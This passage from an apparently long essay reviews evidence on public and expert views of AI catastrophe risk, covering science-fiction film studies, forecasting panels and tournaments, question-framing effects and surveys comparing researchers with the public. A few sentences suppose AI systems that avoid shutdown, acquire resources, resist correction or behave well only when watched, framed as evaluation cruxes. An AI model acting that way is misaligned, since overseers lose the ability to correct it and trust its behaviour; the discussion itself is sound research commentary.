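Neither the label nor the reminder made a significant difference across the whole sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more so when the film questions came first, but this was true only of the most devoted fans. When respondents explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction.

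This is good evidence against the idea that campaigners frighten the public by saying "killer robots", but weaker evidence about the films themselves. Reading a list of titles is much less exposure than watching a two-hour film, and people in both halves of the sample had presumably been seeing such films for years. The experiment tested whether a reminder matters, and a reminder could have no effect even if the films had shaped everyone's views long before. Fearing an armed drone is also different from fearing a superintelligence.

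Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen and measured their attitudes to robots with a standard questionnaire. They recruited 132 of them at a London screening of *Blade Runner* and the rest online. People who had seen more of the films had more positive attitudes, whether the robots were friendly or hostile. The correlation between films seen and negative attitudes was −0.28, so film-watching accounted for about 8% of the variation in negative attitudes. Taken individually, *The Terminator* had no significant link to attitudes, and the only three films that did, *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *Wall-E*, all have sympathetic robots.

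A larger survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024 found a similar pattern for technologies that do not exist yet. People who watched more science fiction were more in favour of developing ways to upload human minds to computers and to make other planets habitable. On a scale of support from 0 to 4, the estimated association with viewing was 0.31 for mind uploading and 0.16 for making planets habitable. People who followed science news closely were also more supportive of both.

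Neither of these surveys shows that films make people like technology. People who already like robots may choose robot films, and an interest in technology could lead someone both to watch science fiction and to welcome inventions. Riek and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their cinema-goers were not typical of the public. Young and Carpenter found a link between heavy viewing and opposition to autonomous weapons, but the same doubt applies because they did not control who watched what. Anyone who cites that link as proof that films cause fear also has to explain why the other two surveys found the opposite association.

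Duck of Minerva's *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (2013) objects that people who worry about killer-robot films overlook the wide range of benign robots in popular culture. People can also like a fictional robot such as R2-D2 and still not want a machine to decide whom to shoot.

For *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in Britain online, well before ChatGPT. They asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 25% mentioned robots, but only 14, about 2%, mentioned fiction. The film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* came up six times and *The Terminator* twice.

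The survey then presented eight common ideas about AI, four hopeful and four frightening. One was that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which Cave and colleagues call the uprising story. Of the respondents, 44% had heard it in the media or in conversation, 45% were concerned about it and 7% were excited. More people thought it likely to come true (30%) than unlikely (16%). Slightly more respondents (51%) were concerned about a story in which machines replace people in jobs and relationships.

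Few respondents mentioned fiction when they defined AI, but their fears may still have come from it. Nobody asked them where their fears came from, and people are often wrong about where they got an idea. Cave and colleagues did not measure which films their respondents had seen, and they say that 14 answers are too few to support a conclusion. The 25% who mentioned robots may be a better clue to the influence of films, because films usually give AI a body. If so, fiction may have affected what people imagine more than how worried they are. In interviews for a doctoral thesis on attitudes to robots, Naneva also found that fiction influenced how people pictured robots.

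Films alone don't easily explain when the fear rose. *The Terminator* came out almost forty years before Americans' concern about AI jumped between 2021 and 2023. The later rise in fear of extinction came mainly from liberals, and it isn't obvious why films would have begun to affect them but not conservatives. Films might still have supplied an image that the news later made seem real. But Scientific American's statement that entertainment "strongly shapes" how people see AI is stronger than these studies support.

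### Talking about AI as if it were human

Fiction could also contribute to the fear through the language people use about AI. Critics worry that journalists and companies constantly anthropomorphize AI, attributing human motives, feelings or thought to it, when they write that a model "thinks" or "decides". If such words make people see AI as a character from a film, describing it without them should reduce people's fear of losing control of it.

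Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this on 815 American volunteers between January and May 2026. Each answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. In the main experiment, the articles were about either large language models or the recommendation systems that choose what people see on services such as Netflix. Each set came in two versions with the same content but different wording. A sentence in one version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", and in the other it ended with "the mechanisms behind them".

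The two versions had much the same effect. Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, including who is to blame when AI does harm, whether humans might lose control and whether AI is good for society. For each, they tested whether the data better fitted the hypothesis that the wording mattered or the hypothesis that it did not. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no meaningful difference on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including loss of control, and was inconclusive on the other. A separate group did change some of their views after reading explicit warnings about AI, so participants' opinions were not simply fixed.

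The result is less decisive for superintelligence than it looks. The finding on loss of control is clear for the two technologies combined and for recommendation systems alone, but inconclusive for language models alone, and few people expect recommendation systems to take over the world. One sitting also cannot reproduce years of headlines, and Hou and colleagues say that small effects could build up over time. Still, critics who blame the public's fear on loose language have little experimental support. Even the plain version told readers that nobody fully understands these systems, which may be worrying enough in any wording.

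### Evidence from things that never happened

Yudkowsky, one of the people most afraid of superintelligence, wrote the best-known warning against reasoning from films, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. When he tried to introduce the subject in the 2000s, he writes, more than half his listeners immediately mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. They would ask "didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" much as they might ask about a real war on another planet, even though they did not believe the films were prophecies. He admits that he made the same mistake when he defended a novelist's character as "crippled" in an argument about real technology, then remembered that the character was fictional.

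In his view, the worst harm is that borrowed stories stop people from using their own imaginations. He also objects that a novelist has to pick one future and fill in the details. Unlike a forecaster, a novelist can't say "I don't know" or tell readers that the hero's weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. If a plot depends on ten independent details, each with an even chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 1 in 1,024, and a film has far more than ten. Someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has singled out one very specific future without the evidence to justify the choice.

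This arithmetic makes detailed plots improbable but counts much less against the lay argument, which has few details. The argument assumes only a machine that is far more capable than people, has aims they did not intend, and cannot be stopped. Showing that time-travelling assassins are impossible does not weaken it. Someone who dismisses the danger because it sounds like a film makes the mistake Yudkowsky describes in reverse, by treating the film as evidence against the danger.

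The usual reply to people who blame films for the fear is that the origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true. skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two 1998 films about objects from space hitting the Earth. The films helped build support for tracking asteroids. Some of that support may have come from people who knew about asteroids only from films, but the asteroids are real. skluug goes further and argues that people write stories about AI turning on humanity because it might really happen. That is less convincing, since people have also written many stories about vampires, which do not exist.

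The origin of the public's fear matters if someone offers that fear as evidence of danger. Suppose the chance of disaster is 5%, and films would make 70% of people afraid whether or not the danger was real. Then a poll showing that 70% are afraid should leave the estimate at 5%. Now suppose people also respond to real signs of danger, so that such a poll is 1.25 times as likely if the danger is real. The poll then raises the chance to about 6%. The chance doesn't fall in either case. Proving that the fear came entirely from films would remove public opinion as evidence about the risk, but it would not weaken the technical case.

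### An experiment that could settle it

To find out how much films matter, researchers would have to control what people watch. They could randomly assign adults to see a film in which AI turns on people, a film with a friendly AI, an equally tense film with no AI, or no film. The tense film without AI is meant to separate fear of machines from the general nervousness that follows a thriller. Some weeks later, in a survey that seemed unconnected, the same people would say whether companies should build superintelligence, how likely they thought it was that humans would lose control, and why. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points in support for caution between two groups, the researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group, or 6,000 in total.

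That would measure the effect of one more film on people who have already seen many. Measuring the effect of growing up with such films would take longer. Researchers could offer a random group of teenagers a year's free access to films about rogue AI and compare them with teenagers who received no offer. Not everyone would accept, but the analysis could adjust for that. Suppose the offer raised the share who watched the films from 20% to 60%, and the share worried about AI from 50% to 52%. If the offer affected only the extra 40% who watched because of it, watching would have made them about 5 percentage points more likely to worry.

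In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose more ambitious experiments, in which participants experience different versions of a simulated future and researchers record how they think and behave. Rahwan and his colleagues accept that there are serious doubts about the validity of such experiments. People may not react to a simulated superintelligence as they would to a real one.

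*The As-If Machine* (2026) gives a hint of how large a film's effect might be. In its experiments, people worked through personalised, AI-assisted "what if" scenarios that made a distant policy risk feel close. Compared with a placebo, the scenarios shifted attitudes to protecting satellites from cyberattack by 0.67 standard deviations, a large effect. Attitudes to science funding shifted by only 0.10, which could have been chance. This may be because people had more settled views on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage.

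The two results give a rough range for the effect of films, although a film is not a personalised scenario. Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about human survival. Assuming that this concern follows a bell curve across the population and that films have increased it in everyone, about 70% would be concerned without films if the effect was as small as the one for science funding. If it was as large as the one for satellites, the figure would be about 48%, slightly less than a majority.

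## How likely is catastrophe? Forecasts by the public, experts and superforecasters

Ordinary Americans are more pessimistic about AI than experts are, but they gave much lower odds of disaster when the Forecasting Research Institute put the same question to both groups. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

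### The people on the panel

These answers come from the ninth survey, or wave, of LEAP, the institute's monthly forecasting panel. During the first three waves, in 2025, the panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions. The institute pays experts $2,000 a year and the public $8 a survey, plus prizes for accuracy, which give people a reason to report what they believe.

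*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that 28% of the experts who agreed to take part had ties to effective altruism, a charitable movement in which many people treat AI as a leading danger, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered. Weighting the answers to correct for these differences changed the results little. But that check covered the first three waves of the survey, which were about AI's progress and uses, and ties to effective altruism could easily matter more for questions about mass death.

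For its public sample, the institute invited about 2,600 people from CloudResearch Connect, an online platform where people take part in research for pay. It chose people who had been especially engaged in its earlier projects, some of which lasted weeks. It then recruited additional Republicans over 50 and people who had not studied beyond high school, and weighted the answers to match the American population. The median participant spent 29 minutes on each survey. Participants are probably more patient than most Americans and more used to thinking in probabilities, and weighting by age or party cannot correct for that.

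Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the public's lower forecasts. The institute compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had forecast badly, and neither group systematically expected faster AI progress than the other.

### What the public expects from AI

A more likely explanation is that the public expects AI to progress more slowly and matter less. In Wave 8, a month earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The public's median answer was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. The institute also asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity scores 8 and the rise of humans scores 10. Among people who had answered the same question nine months before,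 the average was 7.25 for the public, 7.89 for superforecasters and 8.06 for experts.

Yet the public was also the least hopeful of the three groups. Only 42% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. Among the public, 39% thought AI would make people worse at making difficult decisions.

Someone who expects AI to put people out of work and weaken their judgement, but never to become very powerful, could give all of these answers. Such a person would be pessimistic about AI without fearing superintelligence. The institute's account of Wave 9 gives a public median only for the smaller harm event, so it does not show whether the public also considers a far worse event less likely than experts do.

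### From harm to catastrophe

The survey also asked experts for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. They answered both in general and under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI capably assists human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Critics of the panel's first survey complained that even its slow scenario came close to AGI, so the slow-scenario estimates don't assume that progress stops.

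In September the Forecasting Research Institute also began publishing forecasts by AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the median forecast of four leading models, along with the experts' answers when they assumed no particular scenario.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
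| Median expert, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Median expert, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, no scenario | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' estimate was five times as high in the long run if progress was rapid, and more than ten times as high for the period before 2030. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that speed is dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would come first and frighten governments into acting. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. AI's share was roughly 30% assuming slow progress.

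The experts' median probability for a harm event by 2050 was about 30 times their median for a catastrophe. Superforecasters gave the harm event even higher odds than experts did, although they have given extinction very low odds in the past. They seem to think AI could cause harm, but doubt that an accident or attack would escalate enough to end civilisation.

The same experts also expect rapid progress to save lives. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert forecast 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. If that gap lasted from 2050 to 2100, rapid progress would save roughly 55 million people. But by the experts' medians, it also adds eight percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would kill at least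 820 million people at today's population, or about 66 million deaths on average. Both totals leave out a lot, including lives saved from cancer and ageing and the additional losses from extinction, but they are close enough that the medians don't show whether faster progress would be good or bad on balance.

The AI models' forecasts are two to three times as high as the experts' for 2050 and 2100. For 2050, they range from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and that researchers need to learn how far this skill carries over to unusual ones. Whether civilisation will end is a highly unusual question, so the skill may not carry over to it. The models have also learned from much of the same writing about AI risk that human experts read, so their forecasts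 are far from independent of the experts'.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best-known attempt to get experts and superforecasters to resolve their disagreements. The institute ran it from June to October 2022, with 169 participants making forecasts about nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. Participants first worked alone, then argued in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and then joined mixed teams, revising their forecasts as they went. The organisers offered rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

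Months of this did little to bring the two groups' forecasts closer. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. For a catastrophe of the kind LEAP asks about, the medians were 12% and 2.1%. The LEAP experts' 5% lies between them, perhaps because LEAP draws on a wider range of experts than the tournament did. Many of the tournament's experts already worked on existential risk, and 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

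The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to pay people for being right, so they rewarded participants on the distant questions for predicting what other participants would say. People who do well at this also tend to do well on short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether that holds for forecasts over decades. The method could also discourage someone who has good reasons for an unusual view from stating it.

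By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Their overall accuracy on these questions therefore gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' lower figure or the experts' higher one. However, the questions covered several subjects, so the two groups could still have differed in accuracy on AI.

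More recent evidence suggests that the groups differed in accuracy. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had an interest in the result, having argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, but he found that he had underestimated progress too.

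The answers to LEAP's own questions suggest the same. In Wave 8, all three groups predicted the longest software task that an AI system would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and their median forecasts were between 3 and 3.5 hours. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported on 8 May, before the survey closed, that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Someone who underestimated AI's progress could still be right about its danger. But the LEAP experts say that faster progress raises the risk, so anyone whose low estimate of that risk relied on slow progress should now give a higher one.

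### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people, in the adversarial collaboration where the concerned side put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Each side had 11 members, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The institute found the concerned specialists partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

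The two sides had to find cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. This is close to asking whether instrumental convergence occurs in real AI systems.

Even a good crux may not bring people's forecasts closer together. In an invented example, a concerned person puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and thinks there is a 40% chance that evaluators will find this ability. Their estimate would rise to 26% if evaluators found it and fall to 16% if they didn't. These two estimates, weighted by their chances, have to average 20%, because anyone who expects to become more worried should be more worried already. A sceptic starts at 0.12% and gives the finding a 20% chance. Their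 estimate would rise to 0.4% with the finding and fall to 0.05% without it. If evaluators do find the ability, both people become more worried, but the gap between them widens from about 20 percentage points to nearly 26. In the real study, participants expected one of the best cruxes to close the gap by about one percentage point.

Neither side moved much towards the other. They disagreed mainly about the decades after 2030 and about how the world generally works. The sceptics expected change to be slow enough for people to respond, and thought it would be extremely hard to kill everyone. The concerned participants thought that systems more capable than people would probably develop goals of their own, and that people might not be able to correct them. The institute found little sign that the disagreement came from one side misunderstanding the arguments, or from very different expectations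 for the years before 2030.

The groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause human extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how soon the harm might come and whether people would survive it. That still matters a great deal for policy, because a society with several centuries to prepare has little reason to stop building now.

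The result is also some evidence that safety specialists are so worried because people already inclined to worry are the ones who enter the field, rather than because the arguments persuade anyone who studies them closely. The sceptics studied the arguments for weeks, with opponents on hand to answer their questions, and were not persuaded. However, 22 people is a very small sample, and weeks of study are much less than a career.

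### Five per cent or one in 15 million

The tournament's organisers also surveyed the public, and the answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. When asked for a percentage, respondents gave a median 5% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. When asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and given examples of very unlikely events, they gave a median of about 1 in 15 million.

The first answer, 5%, is 750,000 times the second, 1 in 15 million. At today's population, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 410 million deaths on average, and a 1 in 15 million chance to about 550. The public looked about as worried as the experts, whose median for extinction from any cause was 6%, when it answered with a percentage, but far less worried than the superforecasters, who said 1%, when it answered with odds.

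Asking for a percentage encourages people to pick a whole number between 1 and 99, so somebody who thinks extinction is very unlikely but possible may write 1 or 5 without meaning a chance that high. The odds format makes tiny chances easy to express, but its examples of events with odds of one in several million may push people towards similar answers. Because the format and the examples changed together, the comparison cannot show which mattered more. To find out, researchers would need four groups, so that they could test each format with and without the examples.

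Neither answer can be taken as what the public believes, because most people probably had no number in mind until they were asked. An employee of the institute wrote in the online discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that the team was "pretty surprised by the magnitude of the effect".

Whether the public's estimates are given as percentages or as odds could change a government's decision. If a disaster would be a hundred times as bad as success would be good, building a superintelligence is a bad bet whenever the chance of disaster is above about 1%. A government that relied on the public's percentages would therefore refuse to build one, while a government that relied on the public's odds would go ahead.

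The format should matter less for answers near the middle of the scale. The public's 35% for a harm event is about 1 in 3 as odds, and people who believe it can easily express it either way. Comparisons between groups that answered in the same format are also safer, as are changes over time within one survey. Small percentages from people who had never considered the question are the least trustworthy, and most polling on extinction produces figures of this kind.

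The institute's employee, speaking personally, thought the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants because the experts had mostly formed their views beforehand. That is reasonable, and superforecasters who answer 0.38% or 0.12% are clearly not restricting themselves to whole numbers. But it is a guess, since the formats were compared only among the public. It is a little suspicious that 5% is the public's figure for extinction from any cause, AI researchers' figure for extinction from AI and LEAP experts' figure for a lesser catastrophe. Some people may answer 5% simply to mean that they think something is unlikely but wouldn't rule it out.

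The economist Tim Harford objects more bluntly to "P(doom)", the popular shorthand for someone's probability of disaster. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) asks "why not just make up a number". But people who build superintelligence, or forbid it, act as if the danger were below or above some level, even if they never write that level down.

### AI researchers and safety leaders

The largest survey of AI researchers, which Grace and colleagues ran with the research group AI Impacts in 2023, asked about extinction in several ways, and the wording affected the answers. One question had researchers divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%. Another question asked directly for the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".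 The median was again 5%, but the mean was 16.2%, from 1,321 answers.

A third version asked about the same outcome, but only if it came from people's inability to control AI. Its median was 10%, higher than the median for the broader question. One person could not consistently give both answers, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different researchers answered the two questions, however, and describing how the disaster could happen may have made it easier to imagine. The effect is tiny compared with the one in the public survey, which suggests that experts' answers are more stable. But all three versions asked for percentages, so they do not show what researchers would have said if asked for odds.

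The respondents' lack of training in forecasting is a bigger problem for the survey than its low response rate, because nobody has shown that AI researchers are good at predicting events decades away.

A newer survey suggests that support for slowing AI development has grown among AI researchers since 2023. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of respondents wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI, compared with 35% who preferred slower progress in 2023. The size of the change is uncertain because the two surveys may have reached different people and used different questions. These answers also don't show how likely researchers think a catastrophe is.

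Selection matters much more in the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, who had all been invited to a summit on existential dangers. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 25%, and nine of the 59 put it at 70% or higher. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people attending a public event about AI risk at Harvard answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question before the event began. Their mean estimate was 50.5%.

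The estimates therefore tend to be higher among respondents who are more interested in the danger. The high estimates could still be right, since people who study a danger closely may also know the most about it. But 25% is a fair summary only of what leading safety specialists think, not of what experts in general think.

### What could settle the disagreement

Forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 are almost impossible to score, even in 2100. There may be nobody left to score them if the catastrophe happens, and its absence would be only weak evidence about who was right. The sceptics put the risk at 0.12% and the concerned group put it at 20%. Someone who thought in 2023 that the two groups were equally likely to be right should be only about 56% confident in the sceptics if humanity reaches 2100 without a catastrophe. With the tournament's figures of 0.38% and 3%, that confidence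 would be just 51%.

Smaller events are more informative and come sooner. Superforecasters give a harm event by 2050 twice the probability that the public does, so if one happened, an observer who had trusted both groups equally should become 67% confident in the superforecasters. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters think there is a one-in-four chance of it by 2031 and an even chance by 2035. How governments and companies responded would also be evidence about whether an early disaster would make a larger one less likely, which the panel disagrees about.

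Tests of AI systems could provide evidence about the risk without anyone being hurt. If a capable system repeatedly tried to avoid shutdown when doing so served its goal, and training failed to remove the tendency, the sceptics' case would have to rest much more on people's ability to contain it. If successive generations of more capable systems accepted correction even when they could have resisted undetected, the concerned group should become less worried. The second result would be harder to establish, because a system might behave well only when it expected misbehaviour to be caught.

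LEAP offers a slower test. It will run for at least three years and asks the same people about the near and distant future, so the institute will be able to see whether those who forecast 2027 and 2028 most accurately also give higher or lower odds of catastrophe. A clear pattern would be a reason to listen to the more accurate group. But this assumes that people who are good at predicting the next benchmark score are also good at predicting whether humanity will lose control of AI. If superintelligence arrives within a few years, governments will have to decide what to do about it before there is time to check that assumption.

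## Do researchers and the public worry about the same things?

In summer 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers what worried them most about AI. More named hype than existential risk. The public rarely mentions extinction either, unless a pollster brings it up. The two groups share many worries about AI and disagree much more about what it is good for.

### Shared harms, different benefits

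O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London sent survey invitations to 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers to a large online archive. The reported response rate of 7.6% is based on the 7,595 people who started the survey. The analysis uses 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited. Most respondents (77%) worked at universities or research organisations. Some were scientists from other fields who use AI, or social scientists who study it, so not all of them build AI systems.

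The UCL team took the public's views from British surveys from 2023 and put some of the same questions to researchers. Among researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public. Among the public, 36% said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, while fewer than 1% of researchers agreed.

Researchers and the public chose the same top three harms from a list: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They differed only at fourth place, where the public put worse customer service and researchers put less social contact. O'Donovan and colleagues had expected the two groups to hold markedly different opinions. The comparison is inexact because the researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year later, although those working in Britain gave similar answers to the rest. Both groups also chose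 from the same list, which makes agreement more likely than if they had written their own answers.

A study by Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) helps to explain how people can agree about harms and disagree about AI. They surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and compared them with a public sample, using a statistical method that groups people with similar views of risks and benefits. O’Donovan and colleagues report these results:

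| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

If "sceptical" means seeing high risks and few benefits, as the label suggests, about half of each group sees high risks (50% of scientists and 47% of the public). But 62% of scientists fall into the two profiles that see large benefits, compared with 26% of the public. On these figures, scientists are more optimistic than the public mainly because they expect more good from AI, and views on its safety explain much less of the difference.

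American surveys show a similar pattern. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares answers collected in 2024 from 5,410 adults and 1,013 experts, who were drawn from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The two groups were closer in their worries, except about work and relationships.

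| Extremely or very concerned about | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Job losses | 25% | 56% |

Experts may worry less about jobs because they expect to do well themselves. 76% of them thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally, compared with 24% of the public. But experts were more likely than the public to expect AI to lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% versus 33%). Ron Theusch, the truck driver worried about self-driving trucks, is closer to the experts than to the public on this point.

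The experts also disagreed among themselves, with 63% of the men but only 36% of the women expecting AI to have a positive effect on the country. If half the experts had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50%, still far above the public's 17%.

Public opinion has changed little since then. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults that February for *Americans and AI 2026* and found that 16% expected AI to have a positive effect and 40% a negative one. In 2024, 35% had expected a negative effect, but part of the increase may come from the new question asking about "society" instead of "the U.S." The 2026 study did not include experts, so it cannot show whether their optimism has lasted.

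More education does not seem to make people less worried about AI. In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) asked 5,023 adults to rate AI's benefits and risks separately. A third of those with postgraduate degrees rated the benefits as high, compared with a fifth of those who had not studied beyond high school. The postgraduates were also more likely to rate the risks as high (61% compared with 51%). More educated people also differ from others in income and type of work, so these results don't isolate the effect of knowledge. Still, they seem to share the AI scientists' ambivalence, though less strongly.

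### What the 3% can show

The UCL survey's best-known result comes from an open question about respondents' greatest worry, which 3,718 people answered. The research team sorted the answers into about 50 categories, with up to three per answer. Existential risk appeared in 3.4% of answers, or roughly 126. Malicious use was the most common category (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). One respondent worried about what "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations" would do with AI much stupider than HAL or Skynet, not about a rogue machine like those.

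O'Donovan and colleagues call the 3% a "corrective" to AI safety's focus on distant dangers. In their reading, researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology and worry about how people will use it. They want policymakers to stop speculating about the future and work on harms that already concern the public.

But asking people for their greatest worry doesn't measure how likely they think each harm is. A researcher who puts the chance of human extinction at 5% might name disinformation because it is already happening, just as a homeowner might worry most about a leaking roof and still want fire insurance. The UCL result therefore does not conflict with Grace and colleagues' finding that 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

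The 3% for existential risk also depends on how the team drew its categories. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), general fears about safety (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. Together with existential risk, these add up to 12%, more than any single category. The true share is probably lower, because some answers may appear in two of these categories. Four categories about bad or careless use show a similar gap. They add up to 26.8%, but nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of them. If the overlap is similar for the categories related to existential risk, about 11% of researchers were most worried about something close to losing control of AI.

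Even that figure could be too high, because an answer about alignment might refer to a faulty medical system rather than a superintelligence. It could also be too low, since "malicious use" might include someone using AI to start a pandemic. Karanam writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents specified the misuse they feared. She coded most of the answers herself and supports the team's reading, but concedes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about control or alignment.

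Researchers who expected AGI did not usually fear it above everything else, which supports the UCL team more strongly. About half the researchers (51%) agreed that AGI was inevitable, though the survey did not define the term. Only about 5% of them named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with about 1% of those who disagreed. Those who agreed were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

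The survey is also more than two years old. AI has become far more capable since then, and the newer survey Sandle reported suggests that more researchers now want to slow its development. The UCL result is good evidence that few researchers had extinction foremost in mind in 2024, but weak evidence of how likely they thought it was or how they would answer now.

### What the public brings up unprompted

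Americans rarely mention extinction either. In the June 2025 survey, 57% rated AI's risks to society as high. Pew asked this group to give the main reason in their own words, and extinction was not among the main themes. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* reports that 27% thought AI would weaken human abilities and relationships, for instance by making people lazy. Another 18% mentioned the accuracy of information, 17% people's ability to control AI, and 11% crime and other bad uses.

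The 17% who mentioned control are about 10% of all adults, close to the estimate of 11% for researchers. The match may be a coincidence, because the questions were different. The answers about control also include complaints about governments, not only fears that machines will escape control. One man in his sixties, for example, wrote that "Society will be too slow to regulate and control AI".

A higher share, one in five, raised existential risk with YouGov's AI interviewer, but those people had chosen to have a whole conversation about AI.

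Most people seem to think first of the AI they use. When Gottfried and colleagues asked what type of AI came to mind first, 29% of adults mentioned chatbots and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. Someone who pictures a chatbot is more likely to think of false answers or students using it to avoid work than of human extinction.

An older poll shows that people can believe in the danger without worrying about it much. In April 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities found that 22% of American adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years, but 72% said they worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in daily life. Asked to pick the most likely cause of extinction from a list, 42% chose nuclear war and only 4% chose AI, which ranked below asteroids. People's worry was more closely related to whether they expected AI to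 do net harm than to whether they expected extinction.

Concern about AI has grown since then, but people are still much more likely to express concern about extinction when pollsters mention it, as in the Quinnipiac poll, where 73% were at least somewhat concerned about human survival. Many members of the public and many AI researchers take the danger seriously when asked about it directly, but few in either group name it first.

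### Does unfamiliarity explain the disagreement?

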